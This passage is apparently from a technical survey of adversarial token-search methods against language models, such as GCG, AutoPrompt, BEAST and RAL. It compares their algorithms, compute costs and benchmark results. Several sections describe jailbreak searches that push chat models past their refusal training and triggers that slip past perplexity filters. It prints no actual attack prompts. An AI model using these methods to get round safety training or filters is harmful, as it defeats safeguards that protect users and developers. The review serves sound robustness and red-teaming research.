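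| Texts | Trigger length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable film reviews | 1 word | 86.2% | 46% |
| | 3 words | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| | 10 words | 86.2% | 13% |
| Unfavourable film reviews | 3 words | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| SNLI, "entailment" | 1 word | 89.5% | 0.8% |
| SNLI, "neutral" | 1 word | 84.6% | 3.8% |
| SNLI, "contradiction" | 1 word | 86.3% | 78.3% |

The SNLI words worked almost as well on a model that the search had not used, cutting its accuracy on "entailment" pairs from 90.9% to 0.6%.

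Much of this success comes from the training data. People wrote the SNLI sentences, and certain words turn up far more often under one label than under the others. When Wallace and colleagues put words closely associated with "contradiction" in front of "entailment" sentences, one model's accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%. An attacker could have found these words by counting, without gradients or a beam. Some of the most effective words are negations, and a sentence that begins with a negation may really contradict the sentence it is paired with, so part of the drop may not be the model's error.

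### Where the beam helped

For classification, beam search helped little or not at all, and the main experiments with words used a beam width of one. Lengthening the shortlist of candidate tokens helped a great deal, as one would expect if the token ranked first by the gradient is often not the best one. Random restarts ended with similar losses, so there were evidently many effective triggers.

Beam search substantially improved the results on reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking out a span of words from a paragraph. The trigger contained a fixed false answer, and the search chose the tokens around it so that the model would pick that answer for every question of a given type. With a beam width of five, the triggers succeeded on 32% to 48% of the questions, depending on the type, compared with 0.6% to 29% for the false answer alone.

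A wider beam helps when the attack depends on a combination of tokens, as it does in this task. For the classifiers, a single word was often enough. Here, surrounding the false answer with words that often occur near real answers worked only slightly better than using the false answer alone. Shuffling the tokens found by the search lowered the average success rate for all four types of question, for one of them from 39% to 21%.

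### AutoPrompt, 2020

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same step to improve a model's performance. They wanted to know what BERT and RoBERTa had learned before being trained for a particular task. To classify a review, they added trigger tokens and a blank, then had the model fill in the blank. The probability of "positive" is the sum of the probabilities of several words that stand for it.

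AutoPrompt drops the beam. At each step it picks one position, uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens for it, checks all k on a separate batch of texts and keeps the best. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass for the gradient, plus k forward passes for the checks. The search returns the prompt from any step that did best on held-out data.

On short film reviews, the prompts raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% with a handwritten prompt to 82.3%, and RoBERTa's from 85.2% to 91.4%. Some of this gain comes from the words that stand for each label, which Shin and colleagues also chose automatically. The handwritten prompt used one obvious word per label. The search for sentiment prompts, including trials of different settings, took two days on eight graphics processors.

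### Greedy coordinate gradient, 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a version of AutoPrompt that chooses the token position differently. GCG has become the standard coordinate search for language models.

The task in *Claudini* (2026) shows the method without any harmful content. The aim is to find 15 tokens that make a language model output ten particular tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. If the target is y₁ to y₁₀ and the trigger is t, the loss is

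L(t) = − Σ log p( yᵢ | t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ ).

It is low when the model gives each target token a high probability after the trigger and the preceding target tokens. Random targets have no meaning that a search could exploit, so the result depends on how well the search minimises the loss. Each GCG step works as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current sequence to get the gradient at every position.
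2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the greatest estimated fall in loss.
3. Draw B single swaps at random from all the shortlists together. Each one changes a single token of the current sequence.
4. Measure the true loss of all B sequences and keep the one with the lowest.

Zou and colleagues used 20 trigger tokens and ran 500 steps, each testing 512 single-token swaps drawn from a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 640,000 single swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and each step tests a tenth of them.

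The table sets the loops side by side for a trigger of n tokens. The pass counts are for one input text.

| | Universal triggers | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes for the gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Shortlist | k tokens at every position | k tokens at one position | k tokens at every position |
| Candidates checked | Each position's k tokens in up to b sequences | All k swaps | B random swaps from all positions |
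| Forward passes for the checks | k + (n − 1)·b·k | k | B |
| Example for n = 20 | 1,920 (k = 20, b = 5) | 100 (k = 100) | 512 |
| Tokens changed per step | Up to n | At most 1 | 1 |
| Sequences kept during a step | b | 1 | 1 |

If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, a GCG step with 512 swaps uses about 0.6% of its computation on the gradient and the rest on checking the swaps.

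Zou and colleagues tested the methods by trying to make models reproduce exact strings that their training discouraged. On the language model Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded with 88% of 100 strings and AutoPrompt with 25%. On Llama 2, the figures were 57% and 3%. Two methods that optimise embeddings and then convert them to tokens never succeeded. On an easier goal, where many outputs counted as success, GCG reached 99% on Vicuna and AutoPrompt 95%. As with word substitutions, the choice of search method matters most when successful inputs are rare.

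To see why the choice of position makes such a difference, suppose that only three of the 20 positions currently have a swap that lowers the loss. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it makes no progress in 17 out of 20 steps on average, while GCG tries about 77 swaps at those three positions in every step. The settings may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 candidates per step and a shortlist of 256 swaps per position, but AutoPrompt takes all its candidates from one position. If they applied these settings literally, at least half of AutoPrompt's checks were repeats.

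To find a single trigger that works on many inputs, GCG sums the gradients and losses over all of them. It first scales each gradient to the same maximum length so that no single input dominates. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one input and adding the next only when the trigger worked on all the earlier ones.

### What dropping the beam gained and lost

A beam of width five divides its checks among five sequences. After the leftmost position, four fifths of the checks go to sequences that are not the best so far, and these checks are useful only if one of those sequences later becomes the best. GCG uses every check on the best sequence so far. With the 1,920 forward passes used by the sweep in the table, GCG can make nearly four swaps and compute a new gradient before each, while the sweep may change all 20 tokens using one gradient.

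Zou and colleagues' comparison with AutoPrompt shows the value of choosing among all positions. It does not measure the benefit of a beam, because neither method has one. Kuleshov and colleagues' "full beam search", which was probably plain greedy search, could also choose among all positions, which gave it an advantage over a search with a fixed order.

Because GCG keeps only one sequence, it has no alternative to continue from after a bad choice. It can fail as greedy search did in the earlier three-word example, where the search kept A and never tried BC.

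GCG can sometimes still recover, because later steps can replace a swapped token again. The published loop also keeps the best of the B new sequences even if it is worse than the current one, which can lead out of a dead end. Because the last sequence is therefore not always the best, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), which uses GCG to look for the prompt behind a generated picture, runs 3,000 steps and returns the best prompt from the whole run. In Su and colleagues' attack on retrieval models, if none of the shortlisted tokens lowers the loss, the next step tries those ranked just below them.

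How often a single sequence gets stuck depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues' restarts all ended at similar losses. But *ADAPT* reports that when GCG is used to activate a chosen direction inside a language model, prompts optimised in parallel often end with very different losses, and the starting sequence strongly affects whether the search finds a good prompt. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed new optimisers of this kind, mostly by recombining and tuning existing methods. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search stalled.

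### Buffers and populations

Several later methods keep more than one candidate. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, modify GCG for attackers who can query the victim model but have no access to its gradients. Their search, greedy coordinate query, keeps a buffer of the best sequences that it has not yet expanded. In each round it does the following:

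1. Take the sequence with the lowest loss from the buffer and generate a large number of random single swaps.
2. Rank them by their loss on a different model that the attacker can run locally, and keep a shortlist.
3. Query the victim model for the true loss of each sequence on the shortlist.
4. Put a new sequence into the buffer if it is at least as good as the worst one there, which it replaces.

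This is best-first search, like the A* search described earlier but without the penalty for edits already made. A beam search expands all its sequences in every round, whereas best-first search expands only the best sequence and moves to another if that sequence's descendants score worse. In the three-word example, it would expand A first. Since AB and AC have already reached the edit limit, it would then expand B and find BC. Most checks still go to the best sequence, but the search can recover from a bad choice.

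The published pseudocode, however, never removes the expanded sequence from the buffer, so that sequence remains the best until a better one appears, and the search never expands any of the others. Followed literally, it is a greedy search that also stores the next-best sequences. Hayase and colleagues introduced the buffer mainly to save computation, because a program can stop calculating a candidate's loss once it exceeds the worst loss in the buffer.

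*Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts* (2023) compared keeping one candidate with keeping several. It improves long handwritten prompts by having a language model rewrite one sentence at a time. Greedy search easily got stuck, while keeping a pool of the k best prompts and rewriting a randomly chosen one gave significantly better results on both training and test data. These edits replace whole sentences, so the size of the benefit may differ for single-token edits.

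A pool can fill up with near-copies of one sequence, leaving few real alternatives. ADAPT therefore divides its ten prompts into three groups and always keeps the best prompt from each. It fills the remaining places with the prompts that have improved most, up to a limit per group. ADAPT found stronger prompts than GCG, but it also used a different starting procedure and a second kind of swap, so the pool may account for only part of the gain.

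### How much the gradient contributes

Hayase and colleagues call the gradient "a rather weak signal" and also tested a search that uses neither the gradient nor a substitute model. It tries one random token at every position, picks the position where the loss falls most, and tries its remaining candidates there. It needed about half as many queries as sampling random swaps across all positions. Like AutoPrompt, it works on one position per step, but it tests the positions before choosing one.

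Because GCG measures the true loss of every candidate, a poor shortlist only makes good swaps rarer among the candidates. If one swap in 200 lowers the loss, 512 random swaps include at least one of them 92% of the time, so the gradient adds little. If only one in 5,000 does, the chance falls to 10%, and a shortlist in which good swaps are ten times as common raises it to 64%. The gradient should therefore matter more late in a search, when improvements are rarer.

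Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this by running the same coordinate search with the real gradient and with random numbers in its place. They ranked 14 methods by the loss each reached with the same amount of computation. The version with the gradient had an average rank of about 3, and the version with random numbers about 5, roughly level with GCG. A difference of 1.48 was enough for statistical significance, so the gradient did help, but the ranks do not show how much it lowered the loss.

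*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the exact gradient with one predicted from the model's internal state during a forward pass. The prediction uses a linear formula fitted in advance, so the attack needs no backward pass. On one benchmark, GCG's success rates against three language models were 5.0%, 49.4% and 17.2% with the exact gradient and 4.4%, 50.9% and 19.4% with the predicted one. These differences are within the margins of error.

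The predicted gradient made GCG 1.5 to 3 times faster, which is surprising if the gradient is less than 1% of the computation. But these attacks took only seconds per prompt, so they probably checked far fewer swaps than the original GCG. The experiment also doesn't show how much information the predicted gradient contains. Ciosek and colleagues compared it with random suffixes chosen without any search, and they acknowledge that this doesn't test GCG with a random shortlist. In both versions of GCG, most of the improvement may have come from using exact losses to choose among the swaps.

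For very short prompts, checking every token works better than checking a shortlist. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) looked for prompts that make a language model continue a sentence with a chosen token. Its greedy method builds the prompt from back to front, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It is guaranteed to find the best one-token prompt, and it generally beat GCG on prompts of up to three tokens. It may also have used more computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a three-token prompt takes 96,000 forward passes, while GCG checked about 26,000 swaps (34 steps of 768).

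## Beam search without gradients, and how it ranks at equal compute, since 2024

GCG dropped the beam and used all its computation to revise a single trigger. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues introduced BEAST, which brought back the beam, dropped the gradient, and built the trigger from left to right, as a decoder builds a sentence. BEAST was very fast in its first tests, but it finished well behind the better coordinate searches in two 2026 benchmarks that gave every method the same amount of computation.

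### How BEAST builds a trigger

The aim is the same as GCG's, to find a trigger after which the victim model gives a chosen target text a high probability. For a target of d tokens y₁ to y_d and a trigger t, BEAST minimises the perplexity of the target,

exp( − (1/d) Σ log p( yᵢ | t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ ) ).

Averaging the loss and taking the exponential doesn't change the order of the candidates, so this score ranks them exactly as GCG's loss does. The search has one main setting, k:

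1. Run the model on the input text and sample k different tokens from its predictions for the next token. Each is a trigger of length one.
2. Run the model on every kept trigger and sample k different next tokens for each. This gives k² longer triggers.
3. Run the model on each of these, followed by the target text, and compute the score.
4. Keep the k triggers with the lowest scores, and also remember the best trigger found so far.
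5. Go back to step 2 until the triggers have the chosen length, then return the best one found.

With k = 2, suppose the search has kept the single-token triggers P and Q. The model proposes R and S after P, and T and U after Q. If the scores are 3.1 for PR, 2.7 for PS, 2.9 for QT and 3.4 for QU, the search keeps the two lowest, PS and QT. If QT had scored 3.2, the search would have kept PS and PR, and no later step could recover a trigger beginning with Q.

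Because k is both the beam width and the number of tokens tried per sequence, each added token takes k passes to predict next tokens and k² to score the resulting triggers. That is 12 passes for k = 3 and 240 for k = 15, and doubling k roughly quadruples the number of passes. A program can skip the k prediction passes, because the pass that scores a trigger also predicts its next token.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 15 kept triggers have 480,000 possible extensions, and BEAST still tests only 225 of them. It chooses these using the model's own predictions, which don't depend on the target but keep the trigger close to ordinary text, unlike GCG's triggers. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this with a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity is higher than that of every unaltered request. The attack's success rate on one model fell from 89% to 70%, so most of its triggers passed.

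A variant searches for one trigger that works on several inputs. It adds up the model's raw next-token outputs across all the inputs and samples from the combined distribution. This amounts to multiplying the separate probabilities, so a token must be plausible after every input to have a good chance of being sampled. The variant then sums the scores over the inputs, as GCG does.

### What more time bought on the models of 2023

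Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply anyway. Sadasivan and colleagues ran BEAST on 100 harmful requests, using the opening of a compliant reply as the target text. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model that complied with 7% of the requests without a trigger.

| Time per request | Success rate | Extra seconds per extra point |
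|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 66% | – |
| 1 minute | 89% | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 96% | 9 |
| 2.65 minutes | 98% | 20 |

The first row comes from k = 3 and the last from k = 15. The wider search made 20 times as many passes per token and took 16 times as long. Returns diminish much as they did in the 2020 comparison on classifiers, though the narrow search already succeeds on most requests.

Vicuna was easy to attack. On LLaMA-2-7B, whose developers had trained it more carefully to refuse, BEAST succeeded on 9% of the requests in one minute and 12% in two. None of the three rival attacks exceeded 6% in two minutes. Three of the seven models tested complied with more than 90% of the requests without an attack, so a search could raise their rates only slightly.

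The measure of success was lenient. The researchers drew five replies to each prompt and counted a success if at least one avoided every phrase on a list of typical refusals, such as "Sorry". If every request were equally hard, a 66% success rate by this rule would require only 19% of single replies to pass. The true share is between 19% and 66%, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty. A reply can also avoid the listed phrases and still be useless, but when crowd workers read 50 prompts from the widest search with Vicuna's replies, they judged that the model had given the harmful information in 96% of cases.

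With a score that rewards improbable output, the same search also made models answer factual questions less accurately. Human judges found that Vicuna's share of wrong answers rose from 37% to 52%, and LLaMA-2-7B's from 41% to 53%. LLaMA-2-7B, which had mostly withstood the jailbreaks, was thus almost as easy to confuse as Vicuna. However, the baseline was the questions with no added text, so part of the rise might have occurred with any distracting text.

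### Counting operations instead of minutes

Sadasivan and colleagues gave every attack the same time on the same graphics processor, so their comparison depends on how efficiently each program is written. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own implementation of GCG with a popular existing one, using the same settings and 500 steps for each. The two reached nearly the same average loss, 0.60 and 0.63, but one took about 60 minutes and the other 149. Ranking attacks by running time could therefore have put the same algorithm in two different positions.

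Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore argue for comparing attacks by FLOPs. The count puts gradient steps, calls to helper models and queries to the victim on one scale. If a forward pass takes 2NL operations, for a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, a GCG step that tests 128 swaps costs about

(128 + 3) · 2NL,

plus the cost of generating a reply and judging it. The 3 stands for the backward pass and an allowance for the extra work of handling gradients over a whole vocabulary.

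Comparing attacks by number of steps would count one GCG step the same as one try of a ready-made prompt template. Token search is a general way to minimise a loss, but it can take much more compute than trying templates. On one version of the model Tulu 3, GCG took an average of 521 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests, while an attack that only tried templates took 41 trillion.

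Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared the compute used by one search step with that needed to sample one 256-token reply. One BEAST step uses as much compute as sampling 45 replies, and one GCG step as much as 92. This ratio of about two matches the pass counts, since BEAST with k = 15 makes 240 passes per step and GCG tests 512 swaps. The difference is far greater over a whole attack, because BEAST takes one step per trigger token and GCG usually takes hundreds of steps in total.

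Sampling replies takes so much less compute than improving the prompt that an attacker can gain more from extra replies. At equal compute, adding samples to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37 percentage points. The any-of-five rule in the BEAST experiments therefore looks more like a second attack alongside the search than a quirk of measurement.

Beyer and colleagues also tested the prompts from every stage of each attack to see whether later ones were better. GCG improved its prompts consistently, and PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts for another, did so to a lesser extent. The other three attacks, including BEAST, did not. The target models included two with special protection against such attacks, so this result may not hold for a model as weak as Vicuna.

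### Fourteen optimisers with the same budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison ranks the searches by the lowest loss they reach, not by the models' replies. They used their TROPT library to run 14 optimisers on the same tasks, with 20-token triggers and a cap of 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per run. They attacked four open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 26 billion parameters. On each model, every optimiser had three random starts for each of 15 target texts, which makes 180 runs per optimiser.

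Two of the 14 methods, BEAST (with k = 15) and AdvDecoding, were beam searches. AdvDecoding kept 96 sequences and tried ten next tokens for each, taken from the predictions of a separate small language model. Both beam searches ranked below most of the other methods, as did two methods that optimise embeddings and then convert them to tokens. The two best methods were close variants of GCG: PAL, which samples its token swaps slightly differently, and MAC, which averages the gradient over several steps.

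Ben-Tov and Sharif set the compute cap at roughly one original GCG run, or about 256,000 passes, which favours searches that can run indefinitely. BEAST stops when the trigger has 20 tokens, after about 4,800 passes, or an estimated 2% of the cap. AdvDecoding needs about 19,200 passes through the victim model, or 7% to 8%. These estimates agree with Ben-Tov and Sharif's remark that some methods stopped below a tenth of the cap.

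The beam searches did relatively better when the optimisers were ranked at smaller compute budgets, because they reached a low loss quickly and then levelled off. At 10^16 FLOPs, a thirtieth of the full cap, BEAST can finish its whole run, but GCG can complete only about 17 of its 500 steps. GCG swaps one token per step, so by then it cannot have replaced every token of its random starting trigger. PAL, MAC and a third method, RAL, stayed ahead of both beam searches even at low budgets.

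RAL, the coordinate search mentioned earlier, uses random numbers in place of the gradient and roughly matches GCG with the full budget. It needs only the probabilities that the victim model assigns to the target text. RAL tests only 32 swaps per step, so it can take about 270 steps on a budget that allows GCG 17.

The optimiser that ranked last was called HotFlip, but it keeps only one candidate, whereas the 2017 attack of that name used a beam of ten. At each step it makes the flip with the best gradient estimate, without measuring the loss. The token with the best estimate is usually not the best replacement, so a search that never checks its choices often goes wrong. The low ranking is therefore evidence for measuring the true loss, not against the original beam search.

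The ranking was similar in other tests. Its rank correlation was 0.90 with a ranking by how harmful the models' replies were, and 0.94 with a ranking on a different task. In that task, the optimisers had to write passages that an embedding model would place close to a set of search queries. An embedding model turns texts into vectors for a search engine. Ranks do not show how far apart the methods are.

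### Random targets

*Claudini* reports the losses themselves. Its benchmark covers 33 existing methods and five models, with a cap of 10^17 FLOPs. The task is the harmless one used earlier to explain GCG, here forcing ten random tokens with a 15-token trigger. This time BEAST used the whole budget, because the researchers restarted it until the compute ran out. They kept the best trigger from all the runs. With k = 15 and 25 tokens per pass, the budget would cover about 80 complete runs on a seven-billion-parameter model.

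BEAST still had an average loss of 13.58, compared with 4.43 for GCG, and ranked 29th of the 33 methods. These losses are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether they are totals for the ten target tokens or averages per token. It defines the loss as a sum but uses an average when describing one algorithm, and its results table doesn't specify which was used.

Judging by their size, the reported losses are probably averages per token, not totals. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss per token equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. Ehghaghi and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, so that loss would be 10.3 to 11.9 per token, or more than 100 for ten tokens. If 13.58 were a total, BEAST would have raised the probability of each random token to about 26%, and even the worst of the 33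 methods would have reached 17%. More likely by far, these searches had barely changed the model's predictions. The next table therefore presents the losses as averages per token.

| Method | Average loss | Typical probability of a target token |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, with restarts | 13.58 | 1 in 790,000 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 1 in 10,300 |
| Universal triggers | 8.23 | 1 in 3,750 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 1 in 84 |
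| Best existing method, standard settings | 3.23 | 1 in 25 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 2.51 | 1 in 12 |
| Best method designed by AI agents | 1.85 | 1 in 6 |

On this reading, BEAST did worse than a model that gives every token equal probability. This is possible because a language model puts most of its probability on ordinary text, which leaves a string of random tokens with less than an equal share. The three older methods in the table all revise their tokens, and even the weakest made the target tokens about 77 times as probable as BEAST did.

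Poor settings are unlikely to be the main reason for BEAST's low rank. The researchers automatically tuned the 25 best existing methods, with 100 trials each, but BEAST ranked too low to be included. Tuning lowered GCG's loss from 4.43 to 3.26. BEAST would have needed a drop almost eight times as large to match untuned GCG.

The agents' methods in the last row were new combinations of known ones. Two different AI models, working separately, arrived at the same combination, which optimises weighted mixtures of tokens by gradient, gradually forces each mixture towards a single token, and rescales the gradient inside the model using a technique from another attack. The agents depended heavily on this earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on its training targets with the full library of methods, but only 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. Results also varied with the model attacked,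 and on Llama-2-7B plain GCG did slightly better than the two agents' methods that tied for the best average.

Ben-Tov and Sharif manually combined two methods by giving PAL the averaged gradient from MAC. The combination had the best average rank on their benchmark, but its lead over either PAL or MAC was not statistically significant.

### Why the beam falls behind

RAL also uses no gradient and roughly matches GCG, so the lack of a gradient cannot explain BEAST's rank. BEAST differs from the coordinate searches in three other ways that could explain it: it may not use its full budget, it considers only tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and it never changes a token it has chosen.

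BEAST's unused budget only partly explains its result in the TROPT comparison. At the smallest budget, BEAST could finish its run, and three coordinate searches still beat it. In *Claudini*, it used the full budget by restarting and did very badly, but restarting may not be the best use of spare computation. The same budget would have allowed a single run with k at around 137, which the benchmark did not include. AdvDecoding, with a width of 96, was still in the trailing group, though it tried only ten next tokens for each sequence.

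The restriction to likely tokens probably explains most of the failure on random targets. The simplest solution to that task is a trigger that contains the ten target tokens and gets the model to repeat them. One of the AI agents started its search from the target itself and reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets before the researchers disallowed this. A search that samples from the model's predictions will almost never find such a trigger. If a required token has a probability of one in a million at some position, 225 samples will include it about once in 4,400 tries. GCG can insert any token anywhere, and the gradient should help it find the useful ones.

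This makes the benchmark an unusually hard test for BEAST. Likely tokens should be more useful when the target is an ordinary English sentence, as in the TROPT comparison, so the gap may be smaller there. The restriction also makes the text more fluent, which neither benchmark measures because both rank methods by loss alone. An attacker who has to get past a perplexity filter, or a researcher who wants readable text, may accept a higher loss for that fluency.

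The third difference is that BEAST never revises a token, which affects every kind of target. BEAST first scores a trigger when it has only two tokens, and if it keeps the trigger, those two tokens stay fixed while it adds 18 more. A coordinate search always measures the loss of the complete trigger and can correct an early token once the later ones are in place. With the full TROPT budget, RAL makes about 8,000 steps, enough to reconsider each of the 20 positions 400 times on average.

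The exhaustive greedy method in *What's the Magic Word?* also never revised its tokens, yet it generally beat GCG on very short prompts, which leave less to correct. So a search without revision can do well if its candidate list is complete and the trigger is short. BEAST has neither advantage, and no experiment has yet varied the two separately. Running BEAST with randomly chosen tokens would show the effect of restricting its candidates, and continuing from its result with a coordinate search would show the effect of revision.

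### Beam search as a first stage

The second of these experiments resembles *ADAPT*, which uses token search for a different purpose, to find out what a language model represents internally. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break the model's internal state down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Many directions respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. Researchers usually interpret a direction by running the model on a large collection of texts and reading the ones that activate that direction most.

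Searching a collection of existing texts works well for thousands of directions at once, but it takes a lot of compute for a single one, and it can mislead if two properties usually occur together. For example, if every text about a certain topic in the collection is in French, a reader cannot tell whether the direction responds to the topic or to the language. A search that constructs its own input can separate the two. It scores each text by how strongly the text activates the direction, and looks for the highest score.

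Adding tokens only at the end suits this task poorly because ADAPT measures the activation at the last token, so each new token moves the place of measurement. If a direction responds only to the token "foo", a beam search that can only append has to end every good candidate with "foo". It therefore tends towards "foo foo foo", even if different earlier words would produce a stronger response. To avoid this, ADAPT also inserts tokens at random positions in the middle, again sampled from the model's predictions.

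It runs several beams side by side and ranks candidates only within each beam, so the second stage starts from different points. That stage can swap tokens at any position. On average, half of its rounds use candidates from the gradient, as in GCG, and the other half use candidates from the model's predictions.

On Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT found stronger activations than GCG, BEAST and an evolutionary version of GCG. BEAST used a beam width of 128 and 32 new tokens for each sequence, which comes to about 41,000 candidates for a ten-token prompt. By a rough count from its settings, ADAPT tests a similar number, with around two thirds to three quarters of its candidates tested in the beam stage, so its advantage probably does not come from more computation. Inserting tokens in the middle, separate beams and later revision could each have contributed.

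### Breadth against depth

A search with a fixed budget can follow one trigger for a long time or several for a shorter time. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, compared these options for GCG and two of its variants with a total of 500 updates. Their method makes several short runs, continues the most promising triggers, and chooses the best of all the results. It is a kind of beam search that selects only twice, each time after many updates, whereas an ordinary beam search selects after every update.

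Starting several runs generally gave better triggers than starting one, but the benefit often peaked at about ten runs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that too many runs leave fewer updates for the promising triggers, or add weaker triggers to the selection. With GCG, the full method raised the success rate on the model used for the search from 43.7% to 78.7%.

Breadth accounts for only part of this gain. Each trigger had to work on 20 requests at once, and the full method also changed the rule for choosing among finished triggers, giving extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. The success rate was 65.2% when the researchers used the new rule only for the final choice, and 55.0% when they used it only to choose which runs to continue. They did not report a test of several runs using the old rule throughout, which would have isolated the effect of breadth.

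The paper is also a weak source. Xiao and colleagues label the standard deviations in one appendix table as placeholders. In the main text, they report that their method cut the search time with GCG from 471 to 195 minutes, and they credit the staged search. But both searches used 500 updates, which should take the same total time in any order if each needs the same amount of compute and none run in parallel.

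The agents in *Claudini* provide some independent evidence that optimising a moderate number of triggers in parallel works best. The method they built on optimises 16 by default. Two agents tuned this number separately under a fixed budget, and one settled on six and the other on eight. They changed other settings at the same time, so the lower number may suit only that combination. BEAST's result of 13.58 also illustrates the limit of breadth, because dozens of fresh starts did not help a search that could hardly ever propose the tokens it needed.
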